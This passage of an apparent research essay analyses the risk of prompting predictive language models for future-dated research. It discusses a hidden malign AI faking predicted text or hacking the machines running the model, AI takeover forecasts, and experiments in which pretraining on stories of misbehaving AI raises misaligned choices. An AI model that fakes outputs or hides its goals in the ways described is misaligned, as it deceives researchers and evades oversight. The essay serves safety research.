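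Voting also relies on a malign answer being harmless until somebody acts on it. Hubinger and colleagues doubt this is safe to assume, since the predicted AI might, for example, try to hack the computers running the model. If a single malign output is enough to cause disaster, running the model three times instead of once raises the risk from 10.5% to 28%, and the vote comes too late to help.

Research from several runs is also hard to combine by voting. Three runs can all conclude that a certain training method fails, but three essays about deception will differ, and someone has to read them all to find out which claims they share.

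### Feeding predicted research back in

Parallel runs can't supply steps that depend on each other, but a user could try to chain runs by hand. They could ask for the research of one year from now, paste it into a new prompt as if it existed today, ask for the following year's research, and repeat. Each run would be conditioned only a year ahead, yet five runs would seem to give five years of serial research.

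Hubinger and colleagues point out that a year's worth of research is much less likely to appear overnight than over a year, so the prompt becomes less probable each time the user pastes in more research. The chance that a malign AI already exists and has faked all of it stays about the same, so eventually that becomes the better explanation.

Suppose, generously, that a year's worth of research has a one in ten chance of appearing overnight in a natural world, two years' worth one in a hundred, and so on. With the 1% baseline and the 2% hazard rate, the risk of each run is:

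| Run | Research pasted in as already existing | Chance of a malign AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 3% |
| 2 | 1 year | 11% |
| 3 | 2 years | 51% |
| 4 | 3 years | 91% |
| 5 | 4 years | 99% |

The second run alone is already slightly riskier than a single request five years ahead, which has a risk of 10.5%.

Dating the pasted research correctly doesn't make the method safe. If the first run produced forum posts from 2031, the user can paste them in with that date and ask for posts from 2036. Nothing about this prompt is strange, but the horizon is now ten years, so the risk is the same as for a ten-year request.

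The true explanation for the pasted research is an innocent one, that somebody used a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues expect the model to infer this eventually, and the improbability to stop growing at that point. They still consider the inference dangerous, because the predictor the model rates most likely may not be an aligned one.

The model might also recognise the research as its own. Whatever it wrote next would then be a correct prediction of its own writing, so the demand for accuracy would no longer restrict the output. Hubinger and colleagues think a model will probably be able to recognise its own writing more easily than it can write something indistinguishable from the real thing, because many things, such as the factors of a very large number, are easier to check than to produce. They also worry that a model with goals of its own could choose early answers in a chain to make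 the later ones easier to predict.

This rules out most forms of factored cognition, in which copies of a model answer small questions and other copies build on the answers. Training the model on the combined results would directly teach it that such text comes from an AI.

A user can still carry ideas from one run to the next by reading the first result, thinking about it, and asking a better question without pasting anything in. A well-chosen question is far less surprising in a prompt than a year of finished papers. It also conveys much less of the earlier work, so the predicted researchers have to rediscover what the user has just read. Lucassen and Hubinger might accept the drawbacks of joining runs end to end if long unbroken stretches of research prove both important and very unlikely, but they list how to do this at a reasonable risk as an open question.

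### Conditions that delay AI

A user can also keep a later date and condition on something that slows AI development, such as the ban on exporting chip designs in the previous section. Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning on a catastrophic solar flare, or on a dispute between countries that damages supply chains. The event has to slow AI down substantially, and the predictor has to assign it a reasonably high probability, but it doesn't have to be desirable.

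The next table splits the risk in the export ban example by when the malign AI appeared. The ban cut the hazard rate from 5% to 1% a year over ten years, with a 1% baseline.

| Probability of the condition | AI already exists today | AI arises later | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | 1% | 39% | 40% |
| 20% | 5% | 9% | 14% |
| 5% | 17% | 8% | 25% |
| 1% | 50% | 5% | 55% |

The condition removes most of the risk from later AIs in every row. But the less likely the condition is, the more it raises the chance that an existing AI faked it.

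The benefit grows with the horizon, while this cost stays the same. Writing h′ for the hazard rate under the condition, a condition of probability c lowers the risk when

(h − h′) × T > ln(1 − q0 + q0 ÷ c)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For the 5% condition, the right-hand side is 0.17, so the condition helps only if the horizon is longer than about 4.3 years. At three years the risk is 19% with the condition and 15% without it. The 20% condition starts to help after about a year, and the 1% condition after about 17. A user who is only looking a year or two ahead will rarely gain anything from such conditions.

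These figures assume the delay lasts for the whole horizon, which is unlikely for an export ban. If the hazard rate returns to 5% after three years, the 20% condition gives a risk of 35% at ten years instead of 14%. The 5% condition gives 43%, which is worse than no condition.

The nuclear war in the previous section, which some alignment researchers survive, would slow AI for longer. Suppose the predictor gives such a war a probability of 1%, and the war cuts the hazard rate to 0.1% a year. For text from thirty years ahead, the risk is then 52%, compared with 78% with no condition and 76% for the 20% ban with its three-year delay. If the ban somehow held the hazard rate at 1% for all thirty years, the risk would be 29%. A mild event with lasting effects would therefore be best, but such events are rare.

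If the prompt demands a result as well as a delay, the delay should come first in the predicted history. Suppose the result is due in year five, and a world without malign AI would produce it with probability one in five. Without a ban, the risk that a malign AI has arisen by then is 60%. A ban at the start that had a 20% chance of happening, and that holds the hazard rate at 1% a year, lowers the risk to 34%. A ban after year five wouldn't make the result any less likely to be fake, because a malign AI that arose before the ban could already have faked it.

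Lucassen and Hubinger's advice to keep conditions broad applies to delays too. Suppose four independent events, such as an export ban and an earthquake near the main chip factories, each have a 5% probability and would each cut the hazard rate to 1%. If the prompt specifies one of them, the risk at ten years is 25%. If it specifies only that at least one happened, the probability of the condition rises to 19% and the risk falls to 14%. An article from 2036 that mentions in passing that chips have been scarce for a decade would set this broader condition without giving a cause.

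A condition can also be too broad. Conditioning on an article from 2036 about how little AI has progressed would cover even more cases, but the article would also fit a world where a powerful AI is hiding. That AI would meet the condition without doing anything, even if it didn't know about predictors. A condition that chips are scarce at least requires something to have happened to the chips.

### Training only on older text

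Conditioning on something unlikely carries much less risk when the predictor starts with a low probability that a malign AI already exists. If that baseline were 0.1% instead of 1%, the 1% condition in the table would give a risk of 18% instead of 55%. Hubinger and colleagues suggest lowering the baseline by training a model only on text from before some date and asking it about the time between then and the present. The baseline then depends on how likely a hidden superintelligence seemed at that earlier date.

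Suppose a model has read nothing written after 2015. It gives a 0.01% probability to a malign AI already existing then, and a 0.2% chance of one appearing each year afterwards. The user conditions on a large international alignment programme starting in 2016, which the model considers 1% likely, and asks for its results as of 2026. The user would get eleven years of serial research that nobody in the real world did, with about a 3% risk that a malign AI wrote the results. If the probability of a malign AI already existing were 1% and everything else stayed the same, the risk would be 51%.

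Lucassen and Hubinger add that users can choose such conditions with hindsight. If one research agenda failed and people now know that another would have succeeded, users can condition a model with an older cutoff on researchers having chosen the second agenda. This works best if the original choice depended on chance details, because a natural world could then easily have gone the other way.

A model with an earlier training cutoff has less information to draw on. With a 2015 cutoff, its training data would contain nothing about the language models that much of today's alignment research studies, so it would have to predict their invention before it could predict research on them. Its predictions would also have to cover eleven years to reach the present.

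Training a model on everything and then prompting it to respond as if it were an earlier date doesn't avoid this problem. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a paper on using historical models to study people, reports that such prompts don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly connected to the question. Hubinger and colleagues also expect problems with prompts that change past events. A model trained on text up to 2022 has learned that there was no nuclear war in 2020. If the prompt describes one, the model may treat the text as fiction or as a record altered by a deceptive AI.

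### What models of old text can do

Developers have trained several such models in the last two years, mostly for history and finance. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Their paper, *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), compares it with other models, including talkie, on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. GPT-2 XL is an OpenAI model from 2019, and Qwen3-4B is a small modern one.

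| Model | Newest training text | Parameters | Correct answers, easier set |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% |

Some of the gap comes from questions that would have made little sense in 1913 or 1930. Levine and colleagues trained a model with the same design as talkie on modern web text, and removing anachronistic questions roughly halved the difference between the two. They performed similarly on core language understanding and arithmetic. When the prompt contains examples, talkie can write a little Python, a language invented decades after its cutoff. Its correct programs are all single lines or small changes to an example, such as swapping a plus for a minus to turn an encoding function into a decoding one.

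This is some evidence that a model can reason a short way beyond what it has read, but it's very far from writing alignment research. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Poor scans make this text less useful for training. In their experiments, text from conventional scanning software gave models only 30% of the performance per unit of computation that human transcriptions gave, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

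Talkie also predicts the distant future poorly. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that it described 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels, and called a second world war unlikely. A user quoted in Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* was instead told that one would begin in 1936. These are single samples from a fairly weak model, but a 1930 cutoff is still a poor choice for learning about 2026.

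A cutoff in the 2000s or 2010s would suit the purpose better, and a few such models exist. *Wieszcz-XIX* describes ChronoGPT, which comes in yearly versions from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by its date. Its makers wanted to test financial forecasts with models that had not already seen the outcomes. Luo and colleagues report that models of this type train on about 100 billion tokens a year and that the largest have 4 billion parameters. They are too small for research, though the web of the 2010s offers far more text than they use. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues proposed using the text then available to build datasets rich enough to train good models for years to come.

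Newer text is hard to keep out of the training data. When Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM about events after 1913, it showed some knowledge of up to 0.6% of them, depending on the version. They traced a response about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a journal that the library had catalogued under the year of its first issue. A leak like this matters little to a historian, but a few pages about modern AI could raise the baseline that the old cutoff was meant to lower. Hubinger and colleagues see a similar weakness in removing AI-written text from the training data, since a model that has seen any of it is unlikely to learn never to predict an AI.

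Even a perfectly clean model has one piece of evidence about later years, its own existence. Hubinger and colleagues note that a model could take its own size and design into account and assume that every history it predicts must lead to its creation. It would then predict powerful AI in worlds that were supposed to lack it. Talkie isn't yet capable of this. David Duvenaud, one of its developers, said on social media that, as far as the team can tell, it isn't clever enough to work out its own cutoff date. A model able to write useful alignment research might well be clever enough to do so.

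## What do the forecasts of 2026 imply for the choice of date?

All the risks calculated so far use invented rates. Real rates would have to come from forecasts of when someone will build powerful AI, and those published in 2026 differ by more than twenty years. None of them covers the event that matters here, a malign AI deciding what appears on a page, so getting from a forecast to a horizon takes several steps.

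### What the forecasters are forecasting

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. One of its milestones is the automated coder, which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) counts as reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In that update, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the milestone, the date by which he gives it a 50% chance, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

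In November the group forecast when two stronger systems would arrive (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which exists, roughly, when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. All the forecasters now expect this in 2027. The second is a top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. They give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

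Most of the change came from one investigation. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks studying AI research inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it used to.

Other forecasters expect later dates. In July 2026, the median forecast for the "first general AI system" on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from the public, was October 2032. Its criteria include robotic skill, such as assembling a model car, which an AI wouldn't need to write forum posts. In June the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, in which the median expert chose 2050 for AI that is better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts were told to assume that such AI arrives before 2100, and they put the chance of that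 at 80%. Both sets of forecasts are older than METR's report.

### From a median to a yearly chance

The simplest way to turn a forecast into a rate is to assume that the chance of arrival, given that nothing has arrived yet, is the same every year. If the forecaster gives a probability P that the AI arrives within m years, then

chance per year = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/m)

P is one half at the median date. The Metaculus median, October 2032, is 5.8 years after December 2026, so if the annual chance of arrival is constant, it is 1 − 0.5^(1/5.8), or about 11%. Under the same assumption, the cumulative chance of arrival reaches 10% after about 15% of the time to the median has passed.

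The table applies this to each forecast, counting from the start of December 2026. The conversion is only an illustration, and the forecasters don't assume constant rates.

| Forecast | Input | Chance of arrival within a year | Time until the chance reaches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-expert-dominating AI, high end | 65% by the end of 2027 | 62% | 1.3 months |
| Top-expert-dominating AI, low end | 35% by the end of 2027 | 33% | 3.2 months |
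| Superhuman AI researcher | 50% by the end of 2027 | 47% | 2 months |
| Automated coder, Kokotajlo in April | median mid-2028 | 35% | 2.9 months |
| Metaculus, general AI | median October 2032 | 11% | 11 months |
| Forecasting Research Institute | median mid-2050 | 3% | 3.6 years |

The 50% for the superhuman researcher is a cautious reading of "likely". The last row is slightly too high because it leaves out the experts' 20% chance that no such AI arrives this century. Including it gives a 40% chance by 2050, or 2% a year, so the chance reaches 10% after 4.9 years.

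### Where the constant rate goes wrong

A constant rate implies the same risk this December as in any later month, which overstates the near-term risk if a forecaster expects arrival around a particular time. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when the superhuman researcher will arrive. Most of their estimates fall between July 2027 and mid-2028, though one version of their main model gave February 2027.

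Suppose a forecaster's beliefs follow a bell curve centred on September 2027, with a standard deviation of four months. The chance of arrival within three months is then 7%, compared with 21% for a constant rate with the same median. It reaches 10% after nearly four months with the bell curve, compared with six weeks at the constant rate. Within a year, however, the chance is 77% with the bell curve and only 60% at the constant rate. Concentrating the probability around the median therefore makes a request for text from next spring look safer and a request for text from the end of next year look more dangerous.

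The rate probably falls over longer periods. In August, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gave the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. That is about 24% a year until 2030 and 13% a year for the next five years. If the rate stayed at 24%, the chance by 2035 would be 90%.

Such a fall makes sense for somebody who isn't sure whether AI is close or far away. If nobody has built an automated coder by 2030, that is evidence that the problem is harder than the short forecasts assumed, so the chance for 2031 should drop. A very long request is then a little less hopeless than a constant rate suggests, though most of the risk has already built up by that point.

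### Which forecast to use

Past accuracy favours the shorter forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI progress with what people had predicted. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and Todd estimates that what they expected within six months took six to eighteen months. This is a reason to move the expert median of 2050 earlier, but 18 months of errors are not enough to work out by how many years.

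There is also reason to doubt the November forecast, because it rests largely on one investigation of one company. Lifland and colleagues published it quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as they now think it is. Over the same period, Kokotajlo's forecast for the superhuman researcher moved from a 50% chance before 2029 to a likely arrival in 2027. A horizon based on such a forecast can be out of date within three months.

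Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the influential forecasts overestimate what AI can do in ordinary work. He relies on data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. Between June and October, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the forecasts had projected. His objection is serious, but he uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published any as detailed. The November forecast depends mainly on Anthropic, so both sides may be right about the companies they looked at.

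The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) takes a position between them in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". If we read that as 40%, the near-term forecast changes little: the chance reaches 10% after 2.7 months instead of 2.

Someone who can't choose between forecasts should average the chances, because averaging the dates gives a much riskier answer. Suppose a user gives equal weight to the forecast of a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027, the Metaculus median and the expert median of 2050. These forecasts reach a 10% chance after 2, 11 and 43 months, which average about 18 months. By then the first forecast gives a 63% chance of arrival, so the average chance across all three is 28%. The average chance reaches 10% after only five months. The first forecast accounts for about four fifths of the risk over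 those five months, so a user who gives it a third of the weight will have to choose a date only somewhat later than one who fully believes it.

The AI Futures forecasts also need correcting for the possibility that people slow AI down. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia disagreed. If there is a 30% chance that a real slowdown starts soon, and it would cut the arrival rate of a superhuman researcher to a tenth, the chance of one arriving within a year falls from 47% to 35%.

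### From arrival to harm

A powerful AI only spoils the predicted page if it is misaligned and influences what is written there. The chance of a malign page is therefore a product:

chance that powerful AI exists by the date
× chance that it is misaligned, if it exists
× chance that it shapes the page requested, if it exists and is misaligned

In the rule 1/h − L, h is the rate for the whole product, so using the arrival rate instead would give too short a horizon. For example, if the last two factors were each one half (an invented value), the product would be a quarter of the arrival chance.

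| Horizon | Superhuman researcher by the end of 2027 | Metaculus | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 1 year | 12% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| 2 years | 18% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| 5 years | 24% | 11% | 3.4% |

The time until the risk reaches 10% goes from 2 months to just under 10 months under the shortest forecast, from 11 months to 4.3 years under the Metaculus forecast, and from 3.6 years to about 17 years under the experts' median. The two invented halves affect this time about as much as the choice between the AI Futures Project and Metaculus forecasts.

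The figures in the first column can't go above 25%, because the formula applies a single 25% chance of misalignment to all powerful AI. That is reasonable if every company builds its AI in much the same way. If their methods differ, each new system adds another chance of misalignment, so the risk keeps rising after the first powerful AI arrives. The table also leaves out any malign AI that already exists.

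Forecasters have published a great deal about arrival, including dates, models and some record of past errors, but much less about misalignment. Lifland and colleagues write that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. If that means the second factor is close to one, the risk under the shortest forecast reaches 10% after about four months instead of ten. But they are judging the state of the field and don't give a probability.

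The closest thing to a published estimate of harm is a set of warnings about losing control. Eli Lifland, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, is very worried that humanity might no longer control its future within 3 to 12 months. Paul Christiano, whose work on predictors much of the 2023 paper draws on, sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz considers it unlikely, but a realistic possibility, that people pass the point of no return during 2027. All three give time ranges, but only Mowshowitz gives even a rough indication of probability.

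The forecasts also combine the three factors in a way that makes them hard to separate. A commentator from OpenAI complained that some people use "loss of control" to mean human extinction, while others mean that people gradually lose influence. The difference matters a lot for predicted text, because extinction would leave no forum to predict, while gradual loss of influence would leave a busy one where much of the writing reflects what AI systems prefer.

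The evidence is thinnest for the third factor. *The Wire* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a collection of press reports, quotes The Verge on an Anthropic report about mistakes its Claude models made during testing and internal use. Claude gave the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder and submitted incomplete visa applications on a US government website. So AI systems have already put false information into real records. But nothing in the account suggests Claude was trying to mislead readers of research, and a model's mistakes are little evidence of what a powerful AI would do on purpose.

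The third factor also depends on the page's subject. A misaligned AI in 2028 would have an obvious reason to influence posts about detecting deception, but little reason to influence posts about the history of logic. Even with the same forecast, a user might reasonably choose a later date for posts about logic than for posts about detecting deception.

The possible slowdown gives users a new condition to use. The 2023 paper relied on hypothetical export bans and solar flares, but several of the companies involved now support slowing down, so a predictor should assign a much higher probability to news of a slowdown. This example uses the invented 30% chance from above, the shortest forecast, the two halves, and a 1% chance that a malign AI already exists and can fake the news. For text from one year ahead, the risk is 9.7% with no condition and 4.8% if the prompt contains convincing news of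 a slowdown. Most of the remaining risk comes from the hidden AI, whose probability has risen from 1% to more than 3%.

### AI authors are already here

The original proposal was to predict human researchers, and choosing a near date was supposed to help. But AI now does some of the research being published. In June, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. According to thezvi's *AI #189*, the release included solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, with an average of about three hours of computing per question.

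In late November, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Google has also published AI proofs.

These examples change what a predictor should infer from a prompt, as strong computer chess did in the 2023 paper's example. Suppose the predictor expects AI systems to write 30% of next month's posts on a forum, and the prompt describes a result that an AI's post is five times as likely to report as a person's. The odds of an AI author are then five times 30 to 70, which is a probability of 68%. Moving the date from next year to next month would barely lower this probability, because the AI systems that could write the post already exist.

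Mathematics is an extreme case, because a computer can check the result. In AI research, people and AI systems mostly work together. METR found that human researchers at Anthropic remain in control and mainly use AI as a research assistant, though it also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. In informal polls and interviews, employees using the strongest internal model estimated that they were on average 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, which is hard to reconcile with progress that has only doubled. A better guide may be the estimate by Lifland and colleagues that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast as before. On that figure, about 41% of the progress at Anthropic (0.7 ÷ 1.7) depends on AI.

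A prompt for next year's research that specifies human authors describes something increasingly unusual. If the user drops that requirement, the prediction will include text by AI systems. That isn't necessarily dangerous, because an AI author next month is likely to be much like the systems people use now, which are a much smaller worry than a superintelligence from 2040. A near date still excludes most systems that nobody has built yet.

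The date doesn't exclude AI systems that exist but aren't public. The Indian Express reports that the acceleration METR measured came from unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October. OpenAI's mathematics model was also unreleased. A predictor trained on public text has very little information about such systems, so it can't confidently rule out that some are harmful. This should raise the baseline, as Hubinger and colleagues expected.

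A higher baseline increases the risk most when the prompt asks for a result that is unlikely to appear today in a natural world. If that result has a one in five chance of appearing, raising the baseline from 1% to 5% raises the chance of a malign author from about 5% to 21%, and no choice of date can remove this risk.

If alignment research speeds up as much as Anthropic's work on capabilities has, six months of it will soon contain what used to take a year. The user could then condition on a date six months ahead instead of a year ahead and get the same amount of research. Under the shortest forecast, this would lower the chance that a superhuman researcher has arrived from 47% to 27%. But nobody has shown that alignment research is speeding up this much, and AI would have helped to write the extra work. A user who wants purely human work would have to use a model trained on older text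 and ask it about years before AI systems wrote much research.

### Whose forecast counts

A predictive model's forecast of the arrival of AI can differ from its user's, as can its forecast of a nuclear war. In both cases, the risk depends on the model's forecast, not the user's.

Suppose the user agrees with the AI Futures Project and the predictor's forecast matches the Metaculus median. The user thinks a page from a year ahead has a 47% chance of coming from a world with a superhuman researcher, while the predictor's figure is 11%. With the two invented halves, only 2.8% of the predictor's pages come from malign worlds, compared with the 12% the user fears. The user is safer than they think, but the page describes a future they consider unlikely and will be less useful if they are right. If the forecasts are swapped, a user who thinks one year is a cautious choice takes four times the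 risk they intended.

There are reasons to expect a present-day predictor to place AI progress later than it will happen. A model whose training data ends in August 2026 can't have read METR's November report. The models that Wu and colleagues tested also predicted scientific results later than they came, and a model with that bias about science in general probably has it about AI too.

A user can accidentally make a date riskier by adding recent news to the prompt, such as METR's findings and the November forecasts, to get a more accurate prediction. The news shifts the predictor towards an early arrival. Leaving it out keeps the predicted progress slower but makes the prediction less accurate, and this only works while the predictor can't infer the news from its other information.

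For ordinary events, it is now quite practical to ask the model for its probabilities beforehand, as Hubinger and colleagues advise. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters equal or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised forecasters.

AI systems do worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?"), which are the ones a user of a predictor most needs answered. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse than on ordinary ones and seemed not to fully understand the idea of a conditional question. The experts Astral Codex Ten consulted think AI is still behind the top superforecasters on these questions and expect it to improve gradually.

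Two ordinary forecasts can replace the conditional one, at least for an upper limit. The chance of a malign AI, given the condition, can't be higher than

chance of a malign AI by that date ÷ chance of the condition

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a malign AI given the condition is at most the probability of a malign AI divided by the probability of the condition, because a malign AI meets the condition with a probability of at most one. If the model gives a 3% chance of a malign AI by the requested date and a 12% chance of the condition, the risk is at most 25%. The user can therefore tell, without asking any conditional question, that the condition is too unlikely to be safe. The 3% is the less reliable estimate, because a model can't easily forecast an AI that hides.

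The wording of a conditional question matters too. People who ask what will happen to the economy if a party wins an election usually want to know what the victory would cause, but a user of a predictor wants to know what the condition is evidence of. Asked "if a full solution to alignment appears next month, how likely is it that a malign AI exists?", a forecaster who thinks about causes will give the same probability as before, because publishing a paper doesn't create an AI. A predictor writing the paper will treat its appearance as evidence, and the probability may be many times higher. A low forecast could therefore be correct about what the paper would cause but too low for the user's purpose.

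Asking the predictor for a single number in a forecast dated today is much safer than sampling a few hundred news pages from the chosen date and counting how many describe a world with powerful AI. Each page is another run of the predictor, and at a risk of 2.8% each, 200 independent pages would almost certainly include a malign one. The single number takes only a few digits, and the forecaster being predicted is writing in the present.

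## Do present language models treat a future date this way?

All the risks described so far arise only if a later date in the prompt makes the model predict a later world. A model might instead ignore the date, or treat a page dated 2031 as fiction written today. In either case, a later date would add no research and no risk, so the choice of date would not matter. A direct test would change the date in a prompt year by year and record the probability the model gives to an AI author each time. Nobody appears to have published such a test, but researchers have tested parts of the question, starting with the 2023 paper.

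### Newspaper articles from 2050

Hubinger and colleagues gave text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, excerpts from newspaper articles with different dates and asked it whether they were authentic. The model often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, even when nothing else in the article hinted at a year. But its answers were inconsistent. It could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted a story about Democrats doing well in the midterm elections in years that have no midterms, and one about snow in New York in July. The researchers drew only the weak conclusion that the model treats text about the future as fiction. They had also noticed that GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" to mean the real present, even when they explicitly told it to write authentic text from the future.

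These tests led the researchers to remove a future date from the paper's prompt for a full solution to alignment, because they no longer thought the effect was clearly real. The published version has "ARC Technical Report" in its place.

The article on the future of AI ended by naming "an AI writer", but a footnote reports that the model filled in "Sophia" when the words "This article was written by" came directly under the heading, before the article. The predicted author may therefore have changed while the model was writing, perhaps because its own prose looked like an AI's. Or perhaps only AI-written articles tend to end with such a line. Neither explanation makes an AI author likely from the start. The evidence is also thin. It consists of single outputs from one model, and the same prompts later gave different outputs, even at a setting that should remove randomness.

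### A model that says 2041 and writes as if it were 2024

A more recent paper, *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026), supports the remark about "today". It measured the year a model treats as the present both by asking the model and by looking at its grammar. A model that continues "In 1960 there" with "was" and "In 2040 there" with "will" treats 1960 as past and 2040 as future. The year the grammar implies is the first for which present and future forms are more likely than past forms. In 13 base models, which are trained only to continue text, this year differed by an average of 0.85 years from the year the training data ended.

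The researchers then stated a different year in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. They tried 351 years between 1900 and 2250 on a small OLMo 2 model (one billion parameters) that they had fine-tuned with this kind of prompt. When asked, the model gave the stated year 94.6% of the time. The year implied by its tenses matched the stated year only 1.7% of the time and always fell between 2019 and 2030. With 2041 in the system prompt, for example, the model said the year was 2041 but used tenses that fit 2024.

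Larger models did somewhat better, but performance did not improve steadily with size. Qwen3.5-27B adjusted its tenses correctly for 53% of the stated years, while the 9-billion-parameter version did so for 1%. Every other model tested was below 40%.

If the same thing happens with a dated forum page, a user who asks for 2031 will get a page that mentions 2031 but otherwise reads like the present and treats 2029 as the future. Such a page would be safer than the theory predicts, but less useful. However, one verb after "In 2029 there" is a narrow measure of which world a model is describing. A sentence in an assistant's instructions also differs from a date in a document's metadata, which Hubinger and colleagues recommended.

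Training moves the implied year more than prompting does, at least over short distances. When the OLMo 2 developers switched to a second, smaller and better collection of text, the small model's implied year moved from 2021 to 2023. van Adrichem and colleagues also fine-tuned this model on conversations with all the years shifted by a fixed amount. With a target of 2041 its grammar implied 2040, but with a target of 2223 it implied 2022. These results are mildly encouraging for the proposal to train on documents in date order, which would keep moving a model's present forwards, but less so for reaching a distant year by prompting alone.

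### Whom the models name as the author

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest existing test of whether a document's date affects a model's judgment of who wrote it. The researchers gave models a single document and asked whether a human or an AI had written the prose, and which had come up with the ideas. For one check, they took 190 documents that contained dates and replaced every year with 2026. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon each changed at most four of their 190 verdicts on the prose and at most four on the ideas, no more than when the researchers repeated the same prompt. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a weaker model, did respond to the date, changing 29 verdicts on the ideas from human to AI and one from AI to human.

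The strongest models hardly reacted, and the one model that did react moved in the direction the theory predicts. The strong models do use dates in their reasoning, which sometimes makes them less accurate. In 9.5% of its explanations of wholly human texts, Opus 5.5 argued that the text was too old for an AI to have written it. When it made the same argument about texts in which an AI had put human ideas into words, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80% to 35%.

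I don't think we can learn much about dated requests from the 190 documents, because the models were judging finished texts. A date changes the starting odds that an AI wrote a text, but several hundred words of prose are strong evidence that can outweigh them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a text is 10,000 times likelier to come from a human than from an AI. If the new date raises the starting probability of an AI author from 1% to 50%, the final probability rises from 0.0001% to 0.01%, and the answer is "human" both times. A model that is about to write a page has only a heading and a date, so the starting odds almost entirely determine what kind of author it predicts. The test also included no dates after 2026.

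The same experiments do show that present models can do one half of back inference, which is inferring the author from a text. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, although nobody had published the reviews or the reviewers' identities. It had no web access and no list of candidates. A model that can name an author on request has the information it would need to let the inferred author shape its next sentence, though it may not use the information that way.

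A model's ability to identify an author depends on having read that author before. Opus 5.5 identified none of 91 stories by authors it rated as unknown to it. The same is true of AI authors. Fable 5.2 could nearly always name the company behind a text from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but it named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, usually giving an older model from the same company. A present model asked for an AI's writing from 2031 would therefore probably produce something close to the writing of AI systems it has already read. That makes far dates less alarming for now, though an imitation of a scheming AI could still contain bad advice even if its style is wrong.

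### What a model expects an AI to do

If a dated prompt leads a model to predict an AI author, the text it writes depends on how it expects an AI to behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested where that expectation comes from by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. One model saw ordinary web text, and another saw web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two saw ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

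The researchers then prompted each model to act as an AI assistant and choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in 4,174 scenarios. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of these.

| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it filtered out | 31% | 22% |
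| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
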